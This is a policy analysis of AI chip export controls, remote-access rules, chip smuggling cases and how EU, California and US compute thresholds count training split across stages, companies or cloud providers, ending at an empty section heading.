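Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, also puts the ordinary ceiling at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The ceiling applied to buyers that had not passed a security review, so it did not limit the total number of chips in a country. A data-centre company that passed the review got its own allowance, which did not count towards the ceiling, and several such companies could operate in the same country. By 2027, one of them could have held more than six times as many chips as the ceiling allowed. These higher allowances gave other buyers a reason to apply for the review.

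BIS set the allowances for approved companies at about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries without stopping other countries from using AI. Approved companies from allied countries faced percentage limits instead. They could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The amounts these limits allowed would have grown with the companies.

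The national ceiling worked much like a land quota, but BIS improved on the Chinese design in some ways. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, which would have made it harder to reserve part of a country's allowance speculatively. BIS also promised to publish how much of each ceiling remained, whereas Chinese governments generally do not publish their annual land quotas.

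Unlike a land quota, which limits new construction, the chip ceiling limited the number of chips installed at any one time. Chips that failed, moved elsewhere or went missing no longer counted. This makes sense for equipment that wears out, but it also gave companies an incentive to report smuggled chips as lost, since doing so would have made room for more.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for allies. That came closer to licensing by training compute, but a developer could still train such a model in the United States and use it there without a licence.

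### Thirty small buyers could match a country's ceiling

BIS did not want to review every order from universities and ordinary businesses, so the Diffusion Rule exempted up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need about 170 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10^26. BIS described such quantities as well below what the most advanced models require, which was true of a single buyer but not necessarily of several buyers combined.

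It was less true of many buyers together. Dividing the national ceiling by the exemption shows how many it would take:

790,000,000 ÷ 26,900,000 = 29.4

Thirty buyers could therefore have imported more chips in one year than the ceiling allowed in three, without needing a licence. Because the exemption renewed each January, ten buyers could also have exceeded the ceiling by 2027. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the ceiling, so these imports would not have reduced the number of chips left for everyone else.

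The agency had anticipated the more obvious forms of splitting. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a company could not get a larger allowance by setting up subsidiaries or by using more sellers, shipments or intermediaries. Sales through distributors and transfers between companies within the importing country did not qualify. Companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country could not use the exemption anywhere.

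Before shipping, the seller had to obtain a signed statement that the buyer had not used up its limit, and then send BIS a copy within 30 days. The seller also had to give notice before sending a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit. Exporters marked exempt orders with a separate code in their customs filings, according to a Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*.

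A single seller could not have known what its customer had bought elsewhere, but BIS could have checked the customer's total by adding up the statements and customs filings from all sellers. There is no comparable second record for today's training thresholds, because the developer calculates its own FLOP.

The arrangement was weaker against buyers with no common parent. Thirty separate companies could each have made a truthful statement and later pooled their computing power. The exemption did not require BIS to add up purchases by companies that worked together. The regulation also let an owner from an allied country count chips against the limit of another company that would operate them. That may have suited ordinary hosting contracts, but one owner could have spread its chips across several operators' limits.

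Nobody knows how well any of this would have worked. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The same law firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still mattered.

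### Renting chips outside China

The retreat left open whether a Chinese company, which could not lawfully buy the best American chips, could rent time on them in Malaysia. The export rules had never clearly settled this. In 2023 BIS had restricted exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly say whether that included chips that stayed in a foreign owner's data centre and served Chinese customers over the internet.

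Many companies assumed that renting was lawful. BIS had earlier advised, in guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly up the list of importers of advanced American chips. The article attributes this to data centres built for Chinese customers and says that some of the chips probably went on to China.

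Renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for a developer, which can train a model in Malaysia and copy the finished weights home. A control on where chips may go therefore limits what a developer can do only if it also covers who uses the chips. A domestic compute licence would face the same problem with cloud providers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In early 2026 there were reports of a new worldwide licence with tiers based on quantity, but the rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule took another approach. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes it as replacing the worldwide licence with more targeted controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the small-order exemption, the country ceilings and the scheme for approved data centres.

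Under the new test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA, citing the technology site TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. The limit is less than half the old exemption for small orders, but it counts only computing supplied to restricted companies, so a data centre in an allied country that serves local customers can be of any size.

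The rule contains several measures against evasion:

- It adds together "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole.
- It covers indirect customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes a permitted customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.
- It covers later changes of use. An operator that already has the chips needs authorisation before it starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
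- If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

Counting linked sites together is a clear advance on the American air-permit rule, which counts only adjacent land, because it follows the way computing is organised and largely ignores distance. But the test adds up what one data centre, or one linked group, supplies to restricted companies, whereas the old exemption added up what one buyer had received from every seller. A Chinese company that rented a modest amount from each of several unconnected providers might therefore stay below the threshold at every one. BIS will probably have to decide whether the company's own software could make those sites "linked".

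Companies have already started to consider how to organise themselves around the rule's definition of a group. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This is ordinary legal advice, and it may well make compliance easier to check.

Existing data centres that supply "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. The only notable exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. The exporter must report any such arrangement. The exception depends on trustworthy reports of how the chips are used, because a regulator cannot tell from the chips themselves whether they are recommending products or training a language model.

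The rule separately requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS judges each application under these requirements instead of setting a national ceiling, so a country cannot calculate in advance how many chips it may import.

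### Can BIS regulate rented computing?

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has clear authority to impose every part of the rule. Export law covers goods, software and technology, while renting out computing power is a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over such services. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when the rule appeared. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

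BIS also says that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule. It cites cases in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls this claim about past rentals contestable, which seems right given BIS's earlier guidance. The EPA also backdates violations of its temporary-turbine rule to the first day, but it told operators so in advance. Companies that follow published guidance and later learn that they broke the law have less reason to trust new guidance.

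### Sales to China

In January 2026, while the rental question was still unsettled, the administration relaxed its policy on direct sales. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth no longer face a presumption of denial when shipped from the United States to China. BIS reviews those applications case by case. Compute Law Blog gives the bandwidth limit as 6,500 gigabytes per second.

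The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, falls within both limits. Its computing speed is the same as the H100's, so its TPP is also about 15,800. The policy also capped total shipments of a chip to China at half of what the seller had supplied to customers in the United States. This kept most of the supply at home, but it did not set a fixed ceiling on Chinese compute, because the permitted amount would rise with American sales.

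The licences became less important during the year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. The company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October. A quota can go unused for commercial or political reasons, so low licensed sales are poor evidence that a limit is working.

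### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all were H100s, the median would be almost three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement improved from one year to the next.

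Nvidia, by contrast, said that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia was talking about discovered cases, while CNAS tried to estimate the total, including chips that nobody has found. Successful diversions are the least likely to be recorded, as with split land projects in China.

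The largest case to end in a guilty plea by late 2025 involved Hao Global, a company in Texas. In October 2025 the company and its owner admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that lied about what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million of the money came from China. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, under 4% of the CNAS median for a single year.

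In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals who ran another small exporter, ALX Solutions. The prosecutors alleged that the company had sent chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, while payment came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. An American export officer in Singapore reportedly could not confirm that some of the goods had arrived, or find the stated customer at its address. According to the Justice Department, investigators later searched ALX's office and found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

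As prosecutors described them, both cases depended on a false account of where the chips were going, not on keeping each order below a quantity limit. An aggregation rule would have done little to stop this, because authorities can only add up purchases they have attributed to the right buyer. In the California case, visiting the customer's address and comparing payments with shipping records produced better leads than the size of any order.

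The Megaspeed case is at an earlier stage. Infobae, citing NBC News, reported in November 2026 that US authorities were conducting a criminal investigation into whether the company, a Singapore data-centre business and major Nvidia customer, had helped smuggle chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

The case had political effects well before any court could decide it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive led Huang to resign briefly and strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls. Legislators used the allegations about one customer to argue for rules that would apply to every exporter.

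### Bills to track chips and restrict sales

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check where exported AI chips are | Agreed for the defence bill, not law |
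| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access | Agreed for the defence bill, not law |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Agreed for the defence bill, not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department explicit power to license remote use of chips | Passed by the House, not law |

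The AI Overwatch Act has changed since its introduction. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, writes that the House version gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them in that time by resolution. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres. If those provisions survive, they may settle some doubts about whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule.

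The Chip Security Act most directly addresses smuggling. It would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include inspections, company declarations and signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. She says she has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by requiring audits at short notice.

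Knowing where a diverted chip is would not stop anyone from using it, and Infobae points out that the bill provides no way to disable one. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. That would resemble the "offline licensing" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, and would bring export control much closer to licensing computation.

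### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

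Nvidia's later conduct lends him some support. Eastland reports that the company will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. This makes it much harder to object that location tracking might be impossible, although software that works for a cooperative customer may still fail against a smuggler who tampers with it.

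The industry's argument about cost is stronger. Under the November rule, a supplier has to know its customer's customers, and a data centre can fall within the rule because another site shares its workload. Honest companies will bear most of the cost of complying, and a smuggler with forged documents may bear little. Chipmakers also warn that buyers who cannot get American chips will turn to Chinese ones. That would reduce American sales and American influence over the hardware, although it matters less while Chinese suppliers cannot make enough comparable chips.

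Supporters of the controls can reply that even a limit that smugglers partly evade reduces and delays supply. Smuggled chips arrive in uncertain quantities, and their owners cannot easily get support from the manufacturer. Even a modest shortage matters when the leading developers are adding compute quickly. At the growth rate Ansari gives, a developer with half as much compute as the leaders would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth as much about 20 months behind, if they were otherwise equal. Better algorithms could close some of that gap.

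This is a persuasive defence of export controls, whose purpose is to preserve a lead. It is more persuasive about smuggling than about renting, because a Chinese developer that could lawfully rent a large cluster in Malaysia did not need to wait for smuggled chips. It also does not apply easily to a compute cap, which fails if even one developer exceeds it. If the 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate were all H100s in one cluster, the cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks and 10^27 in about seven months. Smugglers have probably scattered the chips among many owners, which would protect a cap only as long as the owners did not train models together.

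## Which computation counts when an AI project is split?

The EU and California both count all the training that one company gives a model, however many stages it uses, so a developer gains nothing by presenting one long run as two short ones. The rules are weaker when separate companies train the same model in turn, because no company clearly has to count the others' training. Most of the computing a model does after release does not count, although it can partly replace training.

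### Ways to divide a training project

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares compute structuring to structuring in banking. A developer can divide training in sequence, by saving a partly trained model and continuing later from the saved weights, or in parallel, with several groups of chips working on copies of the same model and exchanging updates. In either case, the parts may run at different companies or with different cloud providers.

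Each kind of division calls for its own aggregation rule:

| How the project is divided | Rule that would add the parts together |
|---|---|
| In sequence | Count all the training behind the final weights, whenever it took place |
| In parallel | Count every group of chips that exchanges updates for the same model |
| Between companies | Count training by everyone who contributed, even if they have no common owner |
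| Between cloud providers | Combine the providers' records of each customer before comparing the total with the threshold |

Seferis and Fist consider splitting a project in sequence the easiest and cheapest option for a developer, since the technical work hardly changes. Splitting it in parallel across several sites is harder because it needs distributed training. A developer might also disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation. An aggregation rule would not catch disguised training, because the regulator would leave it out of the sum.

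A compute regulator would have to add up work over months or years, whereas an American bank only has to combine cash transactions from one business day. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a leading model within 18 months. They would consider their method successful if it forced an evader to take three years or more, because rivals would have moved on by then. That standard makes sense for monitoring the most advanced models of the day, but less sense for enforcing a compute cap, which a developer can still exceed by training slowly.

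### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

For the Commission, a model begins with the large "pre-training" run that builds its general abilities. Anything that the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same model. This includes work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf. As a general rule, the provider must count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities:

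| Counts towards the 10^25 threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests and safety evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
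| | Failed experiments, and training helper models that score the main model's answers |

Synthetic data is training data produced by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It need not count the computing used to generate public synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Two developers that train on the same data can therefore report different totals if one generated it privately and the other downloaded it.

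Providers must estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total during training. They can choose their own method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 0.8×10^25 FLOP for its main training run and 0.3×10^25 for further training. Each part is below the EU threshold, but the total is above it:

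0.8×10^25 + 0.3×10^25 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP

If one company does both parts, it has to notify the Commission. The 30% margin makes this less certain, because a provider could honestly estimate the total at 0.85×10^25 and still be within the margin. The margin would matter much more under a licensing rule, because developers would gain more from choosing the lower of two defensible estimates.

A different test applies if another company does the further training. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly limits this one-third test to other companies. In the example, the limit is a third of 0.8×10^25, or about 0.27×10^25. The results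 depend heavily on who does the work:

| Who does the further training | FLOP added | Total FLOP | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 0.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | The developer must notify the Commission |
| One other company | 0.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | The other company becomes a provider and probably must notify |
| One other company | 0.25×10^25 | 1.05×10^25 | Apparently nobody has to notify |
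| Two other companies in turn | 0.2×10^25 each | 1.2×10^25 | Apparently nobody has to notify |

The second row includes "probably" because the guidelines state a modifier's full duties only where the original model was already above the threshold. But they also count the earlier training of any weights a developer starts from, which would bring the second company's total to 1.1×10^25.

The third row shows that a single modification can take a model past the threshold while using less than a third of the original compute. Another company can do this with any model trained with more than 0.75×10^25 FLOP. The guidelines have no rule for successive modifications by different companies. They do not specify whether to compare the latest modification with the first model or with the most recent version, or whether to add the compute from earlier modifications. If four companies in turn each used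 just under a third of the compute behind the version they received, they could more than triple the total.

The Commission has some ways to deal with split projects. The one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. Companies that secretly train on the original developer's behalf do not count as separate, and the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider. The rules therefore largely cover coordinated splitting, if the Commission finds out about it. Independent companies that improve each other's published models are harder to deal with, because they may have no plan to avoid the rules.

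The gap also depends on the modifier being able to find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used. Otherwise, the limit for a model below the threshold falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP, which every modification in the table would exceed many times over. A developer that publishes its compute figure therefore makes it easier for others to modify the model without becoming providers.

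For now, few companies could exploit the gap. Adding 0.2×10^25 FLOP takes about 2,000 H100s for a month at 40% utilisation, and the European Commission expects few modifications to pass the one-third test at present. A simple remedy would make any company that releases a modified model responsible for it once the total training compute behind its weights exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The rule would need a minimum amount of added compute, however, or a hobbyist could become responsible by adding a few hours of training to a model just below the threshold.

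### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. If all the figures in the example were ten times larger, the total would be 1.1×10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26. A developer could therefore have stayed below that figure in the first run and passed it later.

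SB 53 also adds a company's revenue to that of its affiliates when it applies the $500 million test for heavier duties. A large group therefore cannot avoid those duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. This revenue rule does not settle how to count computation when unrelated companies train a model one after another. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in effect, so nobody has had to apply it to a divided project.

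### Techniques that reduce the training that counts

Developers can also make a more capable model without doing much more training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this and proposes a remedy for each. Part of its advice concerns US Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, but the same questions arise under any compute threshold.

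Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and it usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, far too many for a regulator to follow. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether all at once or in instalments. They calculate from published training results that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2%, just enough to distinguish from chance.

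Developers could avoid a limit of this kind by staying just under it. A developer could train with 0.95×10^26 FLOP and add 14% more, for a total of 1.08×10^26, and still count as below an American threshold. For work by a single developer, it is better to count all the computation, as the EU and California now do. The 15% limit would be more useful for modifications by other companies. In the example above, it equals 0.12×10^25 FLOP, so it would cover both companies that added 0.2×10^25.

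**Model reuse** means training a new model using an existing one. In distillation, the most common method, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a regulator could either cover the student whenever the teacher exceeded the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for any model made this way.

The tenfold figure is not well supported. It is based partly on student models about a tenth the size of their teachers, but a smaller model may not be as good as its teacher. In the paper's chart of language models, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The reported tenfold savings in training steps come from a different field, in which software agents learn by trial and error.

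A rule that covers the student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold avoids the need to estimate any saving. It would also cover a developer that trains a large model, never releases it and sells only the smaller student. The EU leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total, although it counts the computing used to generate private training data. The EU's guidelines are ambiguous when both models belong to the same company, because they also treat all later development by the original provider as part of one model. A rule based on the teacher could, however, give a small team the same duties as OpenAI. Orca, for example, learned from GPT-4 and was made by six people.

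**Model expansion** enlarges a trained model by adding untrained parts and then training the result. The larger model learns faster because some of it already works, which saved between 20% and 76% of the compute in experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5×10^25 in the United States and 5×10^24 in the EU, or to 2×10^25 and 2×10^24 for a more cautious rule. The EU guidelines now count the compute used to train the original weights as well as the expansion, but they do not adjust for the saving.

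**Extra computing at inference** is the hardest gap to close. During inference, when a finished model answers requests, developers can let it work longer on each one or have it try many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, extra inference can replace even more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the additional inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total.

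Pistillo and Villalobos's example shows how rough such a conversion would be. They describe a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request as three factors of ten, when it is four. The bigger problem is that a regulator approving a training run cannot know how long the model will work on a request, because the person running it decides that, often well after release. As they point out, high costs will limit long runs by ordinary customers, but somebody who wants a single dangerous answer might be willing to pay a thousand times the normal price. A rule on how companies deploy models seems a better way to regulate inference than a training licence.

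All the remedies except the 15% limit and the teacher rule replace a count of operations with an estimate of what the operations achieved. That makes the threshold a better measure of capability but gives developers more to dispute. The adjusted threshold changes by a factor of more than three depending on whether the saving is 20% or 76%. A licensing regulator would probably be better off with a cruder count that it could check.

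### What can cloud providers see?

Most developers that rent chips leave a record with the cloud provider. According to Seferis and Fist, providers already know which hardware a customer ordered and for how long. They also measure the traffic between machines, the data entering and leaving, and the electricity used. They do not normally collect a customer's code or training data, because that would violate the customer's privacy. Providers also hold names, billing details and internet addresses, which would help with "know your customer" checks like those banks perform.

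Seferis and Fist propose a procedure that uses these records in two steps:

1. The provider sorts each job by its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. The limit on operations is well below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 where the law uses 10^26, so that the parts of a divided run still show up.
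2. The provider or regulator gathers one customer's possible training jobs. It adds up jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, an inspector takes a closer look.

The procedure also flags customers whose combined computing speed would let them train a leading model in less than three or four years. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,100 H100s at full speed. Many companies that only run finished models probably rent that much, so inspectors would have to sort through many false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept this, arguing that an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run.

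They conclude that their method works against nearly all the forms of splitting they consider, but they base this on reasoning and did not test it on real cloud records. They acknowledge that the public collections of such records do not resemble records from training leading models. They also say the method fails when the parts of a model can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data.

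When a project is split between several providers, no single provider can see all of it. Each sees a moderate job that starts from existing weights, which looks like ordinary fine-tuning, while its competitors hold the records of the other parts. Seferis and Fist therefore want providers to report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer codes instead of legal names. Each customer would need the same code at every provider for the central body to match the records. Such reporting exists only in part, and they consider getting countries to cooperate the main obstacle.

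Even a central body would miss some split projects, because the procedure adds up jobs for one customer at a time. Two companies that train the same model under their own names would have separate totals, and the regulator would need ownership records, contracts or information from an insider to combine them. Developers that own their data centres, as xAI does, have no cloud provider to report on them.

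It is not clear that EU officials could demand cloud records anyway. Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, their study for the Commission, found the legal authority for this uncertain, and expected providers to resist sharing confidential information about clients. They recommended an easier check, which is to make developers calculate their compute in two ways. The hardware method multiplies chips, speed and time. The other method uses the design of the model, and for many language models it is approximately:

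training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens takes about 0.8×10^25 FLOP, which is also what 8,000 H100s deliver in 30 days at 40% utilisation. If the developer had paid for 11,000 H100s over the same period, it would have to explain what the other 3,000 were used for. The final guidelines let providers choose one method, so the Commission gave up a simple way to notice missing computation.

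### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

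The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group of requests focused on how providers count compute.

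The office has also opened channels that might alert it to a split project. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge. Erben, Negele and colleagues had recommended such protected channels. These channels may be the most practical way to detect splitting between companies, because employees know what the parts are for. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain about its provider, but they must give reasons and are unlikely to know how the provider trained the model.

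Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported on the procedures for the stronger powers while they were still incomplete. The draft rules cover how the Commission will evaluate models, choose independent experts and conduct cases that could end in fines. An industry executive quoted by Help Net Security expects the first year to bring more orders to correct problems than large fines. None of this yet shows whether the Commission would notice a false or incomplete FLOP figure.

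### Are compute thresholds a good legal tool?

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made an early case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in autumn 2024. He argued that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year because computing gets cheaper, but a higher one would miss smaller models that have caught up with older large ones. By his account, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion, on important tests within 18 months of its release.

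Ball also pointed to OpenAI's o1, which performs better when it spends longer on a question, and to training across several data centres. He argued that if the law requires customer checks only above a certain amount of compute, anyone who wants to avoid the checks will know how small to make each part of a project.

Much of Ball's argument has held up. The European Commission's outside experts advised raising the EU threshold because it covered too many models. They also accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, and they cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. Rule-makers have partly answered the point about dividing work among sites, since the American chip rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together. But California and New York both adopted thresholds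 after Ball wrote.

One of those experts, Lennart Heim, had defended thresholds in 2024 in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, a study he co-wrote with Leonie Koessler. The study argues that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that large amounts of compute cost so much that the rules mainly affect rich companies. It recommends using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which officials would then examine more closely.

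*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article from around the same time as Ball's, similarly argues that without some first filter, governments would have to require expensive safety tests of every new model, which would hurt small companies most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can often be measured only after release. In reply to concerns about o1, Transformer suggested that the law could also count reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The EU and California have since done so by including later training, but neither includes the computing a model uses to answer customers.

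The article also called it "vanishingly unlikely" that a company would train a leading model in secret, because the company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government. This reasoning is fair for a single developer with a reputation to protect, but it does not apply to a series of companies that each follow the rules openly while their combined computation passes the threshold. No one has really tested the claim either, since developers report their own figures.

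The argument for a filter is persuasive, but it supports a reporting or licensing threshold much better than a compute cap. Under the AI Act, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A licensing authority could similarly correct mistakes by examining each application. A cap has no second stage, so every gap in how compute is counted lets a developer do what the law was supposed to forbid. Transformer itself opposes making compute the only test of whether a company may release a model.

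## How can hidden or divided computing capacity be found?

A government could probably use satellite images and public records to find a large undisclosed data centre if the owner had made no effort to hide it. Small sites are much harder to find, and rules for adding up divided training runs cannot be applied to hardware the regulator does not know about. Most of the tools researchers recommend for this work are still proposals.

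Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known sites within the rules, keeping new chips under supervision, and finding undeclared capacity. They expect the third task to fail first, because it gets harder as the relevant sites get smaller. If it fails, the regulator supervises only the compute that owners choose to declare. Yet two of the eight plans they compared, one by Aguirre and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no method for finding hidden sites. Both rely heavily on controls built into chips, which older chips may lack.

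Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and what penalty would follow if a regulator found a violation.

### Keeping known sites within the rules

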